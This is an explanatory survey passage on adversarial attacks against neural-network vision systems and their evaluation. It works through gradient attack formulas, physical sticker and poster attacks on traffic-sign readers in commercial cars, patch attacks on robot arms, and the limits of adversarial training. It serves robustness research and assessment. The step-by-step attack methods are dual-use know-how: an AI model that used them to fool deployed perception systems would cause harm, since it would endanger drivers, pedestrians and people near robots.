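Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest possible model, a linear score. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a change η moves the score by w·η, where w is the list of weights. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the small contributions then push in the same direction, and they add up to:

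change in score = ε × m × n

Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score moves by 5. If the system brakes whenever the score is above zero, changing each pixel by 1% stops it from braking for any image that scored less than 5.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, and every weight has size 0.05, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000, or 0.05. The attacker's shift is a hundred times as large, though a person could hardly tell the two images apart.

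Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that an attack that treats the network as linear made a type of network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that the problem is widespread among convolutional networks, which are common in computer vision.

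### How an attack searches

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL contains the slope of the training loss L with respect to each input value. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so it changes every pixel by the full ε.

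Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger method, projected gradient descent, the usual test. It replaces the single step with many small ones of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss at that point.
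3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the operation Π.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times on individual images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

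Both methods require the network's weights. Attackers who lack them can attack a substitute network and try the resulting images on the target. This is called a transfer attack. It can work because many images that fool one network also fool another trained on different data, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

### When a test flatters the network

Suppose a developer tries to protect a network by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy (the share of inputs a network gets right when attacked within the budget) is then high, although the network may be as fragile as before.

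Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this mistake was. They examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hidden or useless gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, using methods such as ignoring a rounding step when calculating the gradient, or averaging the gradient over many draws when the defence added randomness.

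They also listed signs that a test is faulty. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and an attacker without the weights should not beat one who has them. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. An attacker allowed to change the image without limit could replace it entirely, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is failing.

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, even when the network's gradients are sound. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, with pixel changes limited to 8 on the colour scale. A one-step attack cut the model's success at closing a drawer by 5 percentage points, and a ten-step attack cut it by 20. When the task was to move one object near another, success rose by 7 points under the one-step attack and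 fell by 20 under the ten-step one. With 60 runs per condition, the small differences may be due to chance. A robustness figure also means little if the controller can barely do the task even when it isn't attacked. OpenVLA picked up a can only 10% of the time without an attack, and both attacks raised its success by about 30 points by disrupting whatever it was doing wrong.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to get wrong. A network fails on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, whose slope a computer may round to zero when the network is extremely confident, and the other uses a loss that avoids this problem.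 The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. One network was 89% accurate against the version with the ordinary loss but 0% accurate against the version with the other loss. AutoAttack is designed for classifiers, so anyone testing a network that outputs a steering angle has to adapt it.

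Croce and Hein call their suite a minimal test, because passing it gives only an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ share of inputs that survived every attack tried

If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 500 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 45%. The other 450 may be safe, or a better attack may succeed on them too. Lechner and colleagues note that determining exactly whether even one input is safe is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for networks of ordinary size. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench therefore lists both the AutoAttack result and the best result known from any attack for each of its more than 120 models.

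A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a mathematical proof. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, the developers proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of test images correctly under any attack within the budget. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Bounds this close are exceptional, and recognising digits is a far easier problem than driving.

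### From pixels to printed signs

Pixel attacks require the ability to alter the image between the camera and the network. A person with that much access to a car could probably cause more harm by easier means. Someone at the roadside can change only the scene in front of the camera, and the change has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary.

Researchers have met these conditions with printed patterns. Stickers on a real sign can stop a detector from recognising it (a hiding attack), and a printed poster can make a detector report a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). Three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, succeeded 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% of the time when their inventors tested them on networks whose weights they knew. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial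 car in real driving.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. It does not reveal which result belongs to which car. The researchers rebuilt the attacks, generated each one on two publicly available detectors as substitutes for the cars' own, and printed versions for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed-limit signs and one read both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign. The team tried each combination three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the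 sign when the driver needed it.

All four cars recognised every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which involved stop signs and the car that read both types of sign, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported for transfer attacks in the original papers. The original results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car.

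Wang and colleagues found a partial explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could have recognised and stored it. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds with probability h at each:

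chance of hiding a sign = hᵏ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

If h is 50% at each of five moments, a hiding attack works about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Laboratory studies had usually averaged success over all distances, which conceals a weakness at any one distance. The team recalculated the laboratory results for stop signs, using networks whose weights the attacker knew.

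| Attack | Transfer success in its own paper | Combinations in which it fooled a car | Laboratory success, averaged over distances | The same, allowing for sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE, for example, hid the sign in only 3.1% of cases at 15 to 20 metres, so a car with memory would nearly always have detected and stored it at that distance.

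Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car that was fooled had it and the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader. The formula also probably overstates the benefit of memory, since it treats successive moments as independent even though they involve the same sticker in nearly the same light. The difference between the substitute detectors and the cars' own networks may matter as much. Wang and colleagues could not examine those networks, and they leave the cause open.

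The test conditions also favoured the cars. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so it had many more chances to detect the sign and store the result. The team did not try appearing attacks on the cars, although their calculations suggest these are the greater danger. On unfamiliar detectors, SIB's fake stop signs would succeed 64% of the time, compared with 12% for its attacks that hide real ones.

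The study shows that a vulnerable network can be part of a much less vulnerable system. The cars' protection came at least partly from ordinary logic that stores a sign until the car has passed it. An end-to-end controller that acts only on the current image has no such memory, so results from commercial sign readers may understate its vulnerability.

### Attacks on end-to-end driving models

The evidence on complete driving models comes mostly from simulators. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, as the models drove in the CARLA simulator. The attackers had no access to either model and simulated three kinds of camera interference: blur, coloured stripes, and faint patterns that object detectors mistake for extra objects. The other sensors worked normally. A model's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes,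 multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence.

With blur on every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Even with blur on only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36, which corresponds to finishing the route after hitting two vehicles. Interfuser scored 70, which corresponds to running one red light. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to a separate safety controller that restricts its actions. Without an attack, the same restrictions made it drive so slowly that it ran out of time.

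These figures all come from one route of 1,130 metres, so they are less exact than they look. The most severe stripes reduced Transfuser's score to 0.3 when they appeared on every frame but left it at 100 when they appeared on every fourth. Interfuser did better under several attacks than with no attack. The collapse under constant blur is too large to be chance, but the other results can't be used to rank attacks or models. The blur was plainly visible, so this part of the experiment resembles a test of a faulty camera more than a search for imperceptible changes that cause failures.

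Testers with full access to a jointly trained model such as UniAD can also disturb the signals passing between its stages, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024). No roadside attacker could do this, but testers can use it to find which stage is fragile. Other testers search for dangerous behaviour from surrounding vehicles instead of dangerous pixels. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that both UniAD and VAD drove markedly worse in such traffic.

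### Attacks on vision-language-action models

Attacking a robot arm costs less than attacking a car, and researchers have tested attacks on real arms. Most of these attacks place a printed patch in the camera's view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacked OpenVLA on LIBERO's simulated household tasks, and also used a patch to send a real arm to a chosen position and hold it there. The arm resumed its task when the experimenters removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) ran two tasks on a real robot, with 50 trials of each task in each condition. Its attacker had partial access to the model and saw only the first part of each task.

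| Attack | Tasks failed without attack | Tasks failed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, simulation, attacker has the model | 23.5% | 100% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, simulation, attacker lacks the model | 23.5% | 86.0% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, real robot, putting a bottle into a pot | 28% | 88% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, real robot, moving a toy tiger between bowls | 42% | 92% |

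Other attacks have had similar effects. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), three kinds of patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks to between 0% and 7%. A detector that triggered a countermeasure raised it to between 42% and 73%. The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a patterned ball, three centimetres across, instead of a patch. Placing the ball in the scene reduced the success of two other models by 31% to 40% on average over 13 tasks.

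Headline rates like these often include failures that the attack did not cause. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), for example, defines attack success as the share of tasks that fail. By that measure, OpenVLA in the first row of the table would have a 23.5% attack success rate with no attack. Covering part of the camera's view can also cause failures, even without an adversarial pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that 39.5% of tasks failed with a plain patch, so the pattern accounts for about half of the 86% failure rate for an attacker without access to the model. An attack test needs one control with no patch and another with a plain patch of the same size in the same place.

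Closed-loop tests matter for adversarial attacks, as they do for ordinary errors, because small shifts in movement may add up to a failure only after several plans. *BadWAM* (2026) therefore recalculates its attack each time the robot makes a new plan. It targets world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. Its subtitle describes a case in which they "Dream Right but Act Wrong", which a guard that checked only the predicted images would miss.

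*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studied what happens after the attack stops. Removing a patch restores the camera image but not the position of the arm or of anything it has knocked over, so the controller has to continue from a situation it would never have reached by behaving well. The researchers trained an add-on to recover from such situations. Its success depended strongly on how soon it intervened, so a detector that recognises every patch may still be too slow for the robot to complete its task.

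### What an assessor can conclude

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, which is enough to refute a claim such as "no object on the table can make this arm leave its work area". It also gives developers a specific case to correct. It does not show how often the controller will fail in ordinary use, because the attacker chooses the input to cause a failure.

The linear score shows how much the two can differ. The attack shifts the score by 5 every time. For random changes of the same size, 5 is a hundred standard deviations, so the probability of such a shift is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. An assessor who took the attack's 100% success rate as a failure rate would be far too pessimistic. Relying on the tiny probability would be just as wrong, because rain, glare and dirt change many pixels together and might push the score in a harmful direction. Only tests with natural disturbances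 can establish how often that happens.

An attack therefore gives no evidence about p in the formula for harmful failures per hour, the chance that a decision is wrong in normal operation, but a closed-loop attack can give some evidence about q, the share of runs of wrong decisions that end in harm. A patch that stays in view causes one long run of wrong decisions, and the test shows whether the rest of the system, including any runtime guard, stops the machine in time. To learn this, the assessor has to attack the whole system, as Wang and colleagues did with their cars, because results for the network alone can be far worse.

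How often deliberate attacks cause failures on the road depends on how many people try them and how often they succeed. A laboratory can measure the success rate but not the number of attempts. Past experience is a weak guide to either, because cars of the same model generally run the same network. The two sign attacks that worked in the NDSS study worked on every attempt. Anyone who discovered such an attack could print it for any number of junctions, so a failure that had never occurred on the road could become common within days.

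## Adversarial training and its limits on image classifiers

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter each training image as the network learns, then trains the network on the altered version. Many other defences failed under well-designed attacks, but this one has partly held up. Researchers have studied it mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Classifying these photographs is far easier than driving, so if the method struggles with them, there is little reason to expect it to be enough on the road.

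### Training against the worst case

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are, Mądry and colleagues used the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes δ, usually all those within the attack budget ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images the attack finds. This min-max objective is appealing because it defines what a robust network would have to achieve. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no permitted change could make the network misclassify it. In practice, the attack may miss the worst change, and robustness on the training images may not carry over to new ones.

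For CIFAR-10, the training loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 colour scale.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Discard the altered images and take the next batch. When the same photograph comes round again, the network has changed, so the attack starts afresh.

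Changing the weights in step 3 can also change which alteration is worst, so the step might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies the step for smooth functions, because the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at the worst alteration. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

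Adversarial training needs a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack that allowed large perturbations, it learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces but had no resistance to a many-step attack. Small networks trained against the many-step attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task well.

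Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With the usual ten steps, each update takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Mądry's best CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack and 87.3% without an attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% without an attack.

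Later researchers changed the objective in two ways that are now common. TRADES, which dates from 2019, separates being right from being steady:

minimise over θ: the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

D measures how far apart the network's class probabilities are for the original and altered images. The first term rewards a correct answer on the original. The second penalises any change of answer under attack, even when the original answer was wrong. The developer chooses β, and a larger value generally raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

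Adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020, addresses a different problem, overfitting to the attacked training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical case, in which a network's robust accuracy on test images jumped when the training program first reduced its step size, after 100 passes through the data, and then fell as training continued. Weight perturbation adds a second attack, on the network itself. Before each update, the program nudges the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the altered images, calculates the gradient there, and applies the resulting correction to the original weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, and these tend to do better on new images. In a comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), a small network trained this way had 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10,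 and 54.1% and 25.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Why robustness may cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raises clean accuracy only when training data are scarce. It did so with a small sample of handwritten digits, but the benefit shrank as they added data. On the full datasets, adversarial training generally lowered clean accuracy, and larger perturbation budgets lowered it more. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where they tested each network with the budget used to train it.

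| Attack budget (of 255) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Training on an equal mix of original and altered images didn't avoid the problem. At a budget of 8, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

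To explain this, Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which they could prove the conflict exists. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals the class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01. The result is, on average, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will therefore rely on the weak features.

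An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 on average, so that together they indicate the wrong class. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. If clean accuracy is 1 − δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, the theorem states:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 95%, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The reason is that attacked inputs look exactly like a rare kind of natural input. In 5% of natural cases the strong feature is wrong, and so disagrees with the weak ones, which are right. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these. Under attack, the same disagreement appears in 95% of cases, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the difference,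 so it still sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (Under attack, the remaining 5% have every feature pointing the wrong way. Getting those right would use up clean accuracy for almost no gain.)

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. At 95%, a classifier can be just as accurate under attack by ignoring the weak features. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is part of the problem itself.

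The toy problem may not represent photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the toy attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. A natural input whose weak features all lean towards −1 nearly always belongs to class −1, so a classifier that changes its answer is behaving correctly. This objection seems right about the toy problem, but people can usually still recognise the cat in an adversarial photograph of one.

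*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. If pictures from different classes are almost never close together, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and current training methods do not find it. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, but argued that today's networks may still get part of their accuracy from brittle features and lose it when adversarial training removes those features.

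A more specific version of the reply is that the networks are too small. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result of this kind in 2021. Suppose that a network with p weights fits n training examples, each with d input values, so closely that it also fits the noise in their labels. Then, leaving out constants:

sensitivity of the output to the input ≥ about √(n × d ÷ p)

About n weights are enough to fit n training examples, but the network's output may then be √d times as sensitive as it needs to be, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values per image, that is about 55 times. Fitting the examples smoothly takes about n × d weights, or roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is more than most CIFAR-10 networks have. The theorem gives a reason why networks large enough to be accurate may be far too small to be robust.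 However, having enough weights does not guarantee robustness, and some networks already seem to have enough, although this estimate leaves out the theorem's constants. The network that held the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy in early 2023 had 267 million weights and scored about 71%.

### How far scale has gone

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested directly whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, which image generators had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. Then they fitted a formula to the results:

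loss under attack and without it, combined = A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, a, b and E are constants that depend partly on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

According to the formula, earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. By correcting this and using more computing power, the group trained a network with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Both figures are well above those of 2017, which is good evidence that part of the old trade-off came from limited data and model size. Some of the trade-off remains, since the best ordinary networks are close to 100% accurate on clean images.

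The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect artificial images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To find out why there should be a ceiling at all, three members of the group looked at the 2,629 test images on which the attack had fooled their best network. They were often fooled too, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The match is less impressive than it looks, because all three participants were on the research team and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. But the images do help explain the ceiling. In 727 of them, the attack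 had removed the original object or produced something resembling another one, so the original label was no longer correct.

Such images explain only a minority of the failures. Excluding them raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the network still fails on about one in five images that people can usually recognise.

In April 2026, the 2024 network was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard. A variant called MeanSparse had seemed to do better, with 75.28% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack suite, but an attack adapted to it reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the leading network had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard for the perturbation budget of 8, none of them from after 2024. The list depends on what researchers submit, so this may reflect waning interest as much as a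 lack of progress.

Large models trained in the ordinary way are also becoming harder to fool, though slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of visible change, among them coloured geometric masks, artistic renderings, and corruptions such as noise and blur, and the attacker never needed access to the model. For models trained on x images, they fitted:

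attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(x)

Each tenfold increase in data is therefore associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points. The formula gives 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. If the trend continued, reaching 10% would take about ten thousand times as much data as the largest set contains. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger drop, of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so some of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size. Data quality also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% and was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of some rivals'.

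Another approach uses the computing power when the model is run. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models 200 photographs that earlier researchers had altered to fool commercial chatbots. The models chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after reasoning in words.

| Model | Adversarial training | Altered images, immediate answer | Altered images, after reasoning | Unaltered images, after reasoning |
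|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 82.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image encoder only | 56.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust. The gains in this experiment are 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points, but with 200 images the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Their direct attacks on the models support the conclusion better. These tests added computation by repeating a defensive instruction up to five times. With a very large budget of 64, this raised the average number of attack steps needed to fool the extensively trained model from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained model. An attacker with a computer can still run 63 steps without much difficulty, and a controller that makes ten decisions a second has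 little time for reasoning. The table also shows that the old trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists in much larger models, since the two robust ones scored about ten points lower on unaltered images.

### Perceptual manifolds

If scale alone is not enough to make networks robust, the underlying reason may be geometrical, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, say "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% probability. This set may include photographs of cats, but also any pattern of dots that the network mistakes for a cat. They claim that it is enormously larger than the set of images a person would call a cat, and therefore passes very close to every other image.

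To explore the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and adjust its pixels until the network is more than 90% confident, then repeat this for up to a million starting images. They measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the images along D independent directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

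If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, this measure equals k. The other measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. In a space of d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). In 20 dimensions, about 15% of images have a second neighbour at least 10% further away than the first, while in 500 dimensions practically none do. With a limited sample, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

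| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by an ordinary network (0% robust accuracy) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and the ordinary network's "cats" have a dimension of 3,060 by the first measure, so they extend in nearly every possible direction. Salvatore and colleagues often compare 3,060 with 20 for natural images, but that mixes the two measures. The first measure gives 3,060 against 10, and the second gives at least 500 against 20. The gap also appears with larger photographs, where a standard network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs themselves. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave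 similar figures, and they were as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

A simple model links dimension to distance. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance to it from a random image is:

squared distance ≈ (D − d) ÷ 6 + max(0, √(d ÷ 6) − R)²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With the values they chose for CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in all directions. But an attacker who may change each of 3,072 values by 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3. The model shows that the distance falls as the dimension rises, but not that high dimension is enough to make a network vulnerable.

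Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. The predictions were that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional manifolds, and that lower-dimensional manifolds would be further from a random image. Both held, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce this dimension. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter than those from noise. Samples from nearly all networks and classes looked like noise, but the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, all in classes with unusually low dimensions. In one network, the participation ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses.

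The correlation is strong, but it does not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training could make a network robust by some other route and shrink the manifold as a side effect. The samples also start as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change makes the network confidently classify any noise image as a cat, the samples will keep almost all of the noise's dimensions, so a participation ratio near 3,072 is partly a measure of how easily the network is fooled. The fixed threshold of 90% also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs they classify correctly. Their manifolds therefore leave out many ordinary pictures of the class that the manifolds of ordinary networks include.

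One of the networks had 43% robust accuracy even though its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. This counts against the stronger claim that robustness is impossible without low dimension. Low dimension may still be necessary to close the remaining gap to human performance. Testing this would require training networks to shrink the manifold directly, without adversarial examples, and checking whether robust accuracy rose.

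### Changes that the training did not cover

The min-max objective protects only against the changes in S. Mądry's network for handwritten digits was trained with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It withstood even strong attacks within that budget 89% of the time, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. The models that McDonald and colleagues attacked lost their protection more gradually. FARE-LLaVA was trained with a budget of only 2. At a budget of 16, an attack needed 19 steps on average to fool it, compared with 6 for the model without adversarial training. At 64, the averages were 6.7 and 6.2 steps, so the advantage had almost disappeared.

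A different kind of alteration can do as much damage as a larger one. An attacker may, for example, change a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. For ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different ways of measuring an attack's size. The benchmark MultiRobustBench uses nine kinds of change, including recolouring and elastic distortion, at 20 strengths each. It ranks networks by both their average and their worst result, because a good average can hide a kind of attack that nearly always works.

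Training on visible changes has the same limitation. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a standard network on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The network became much better at recognising objects behind masks of new shapes, but the improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours. People named more than 93% of the objects correctly even behind the densest masks.

Most natural corruptions also lie outside S. Fog or low sun changes many pixels together, by far more than 8 steps on the colour scale. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks better at coping with noise and blur, which alter fine detail, but worse with fog and reduced contrast, which alter the whole picture. This trade-off could make a car less safe.

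A developer can respond by widening S to include more kinds of change and larger ones. However, raising the budget from 2 to 8 lowered the clean accuracy of Tsipras's CIFAR-10 network by ten points. S also can't be widened indefinitely, because the objective uses the same label y for every change in S, and that label has to stay correct. Bartoldson's 727 images show that y is already wrong for some changed images at a budget of 8, and a wider S would contain more of them.

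## What adversarial training does to robots and self-driving cars

When adversarial training lowers an image classifier's accuracy by five percentage points, the classifier gets five more photographs in every hundred wrong. On a robot, the same loss could be harmless or disastrous, depending on where the extra errors fall. They might be scattered across single frames and corrected by the next decision, or they might all occur in one narrow corridor, where the robot fails every time. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of where the errors fall, tested it on a small wheeled robot, and concluded that adversarial training did more harm than good. Later experiments with larger networks had more mixed results.

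### Where the extra errors fall

Lechner and colleagues count a decision as wrong when its loss exceeds a threshold η, and they distinguish three patterns of error:

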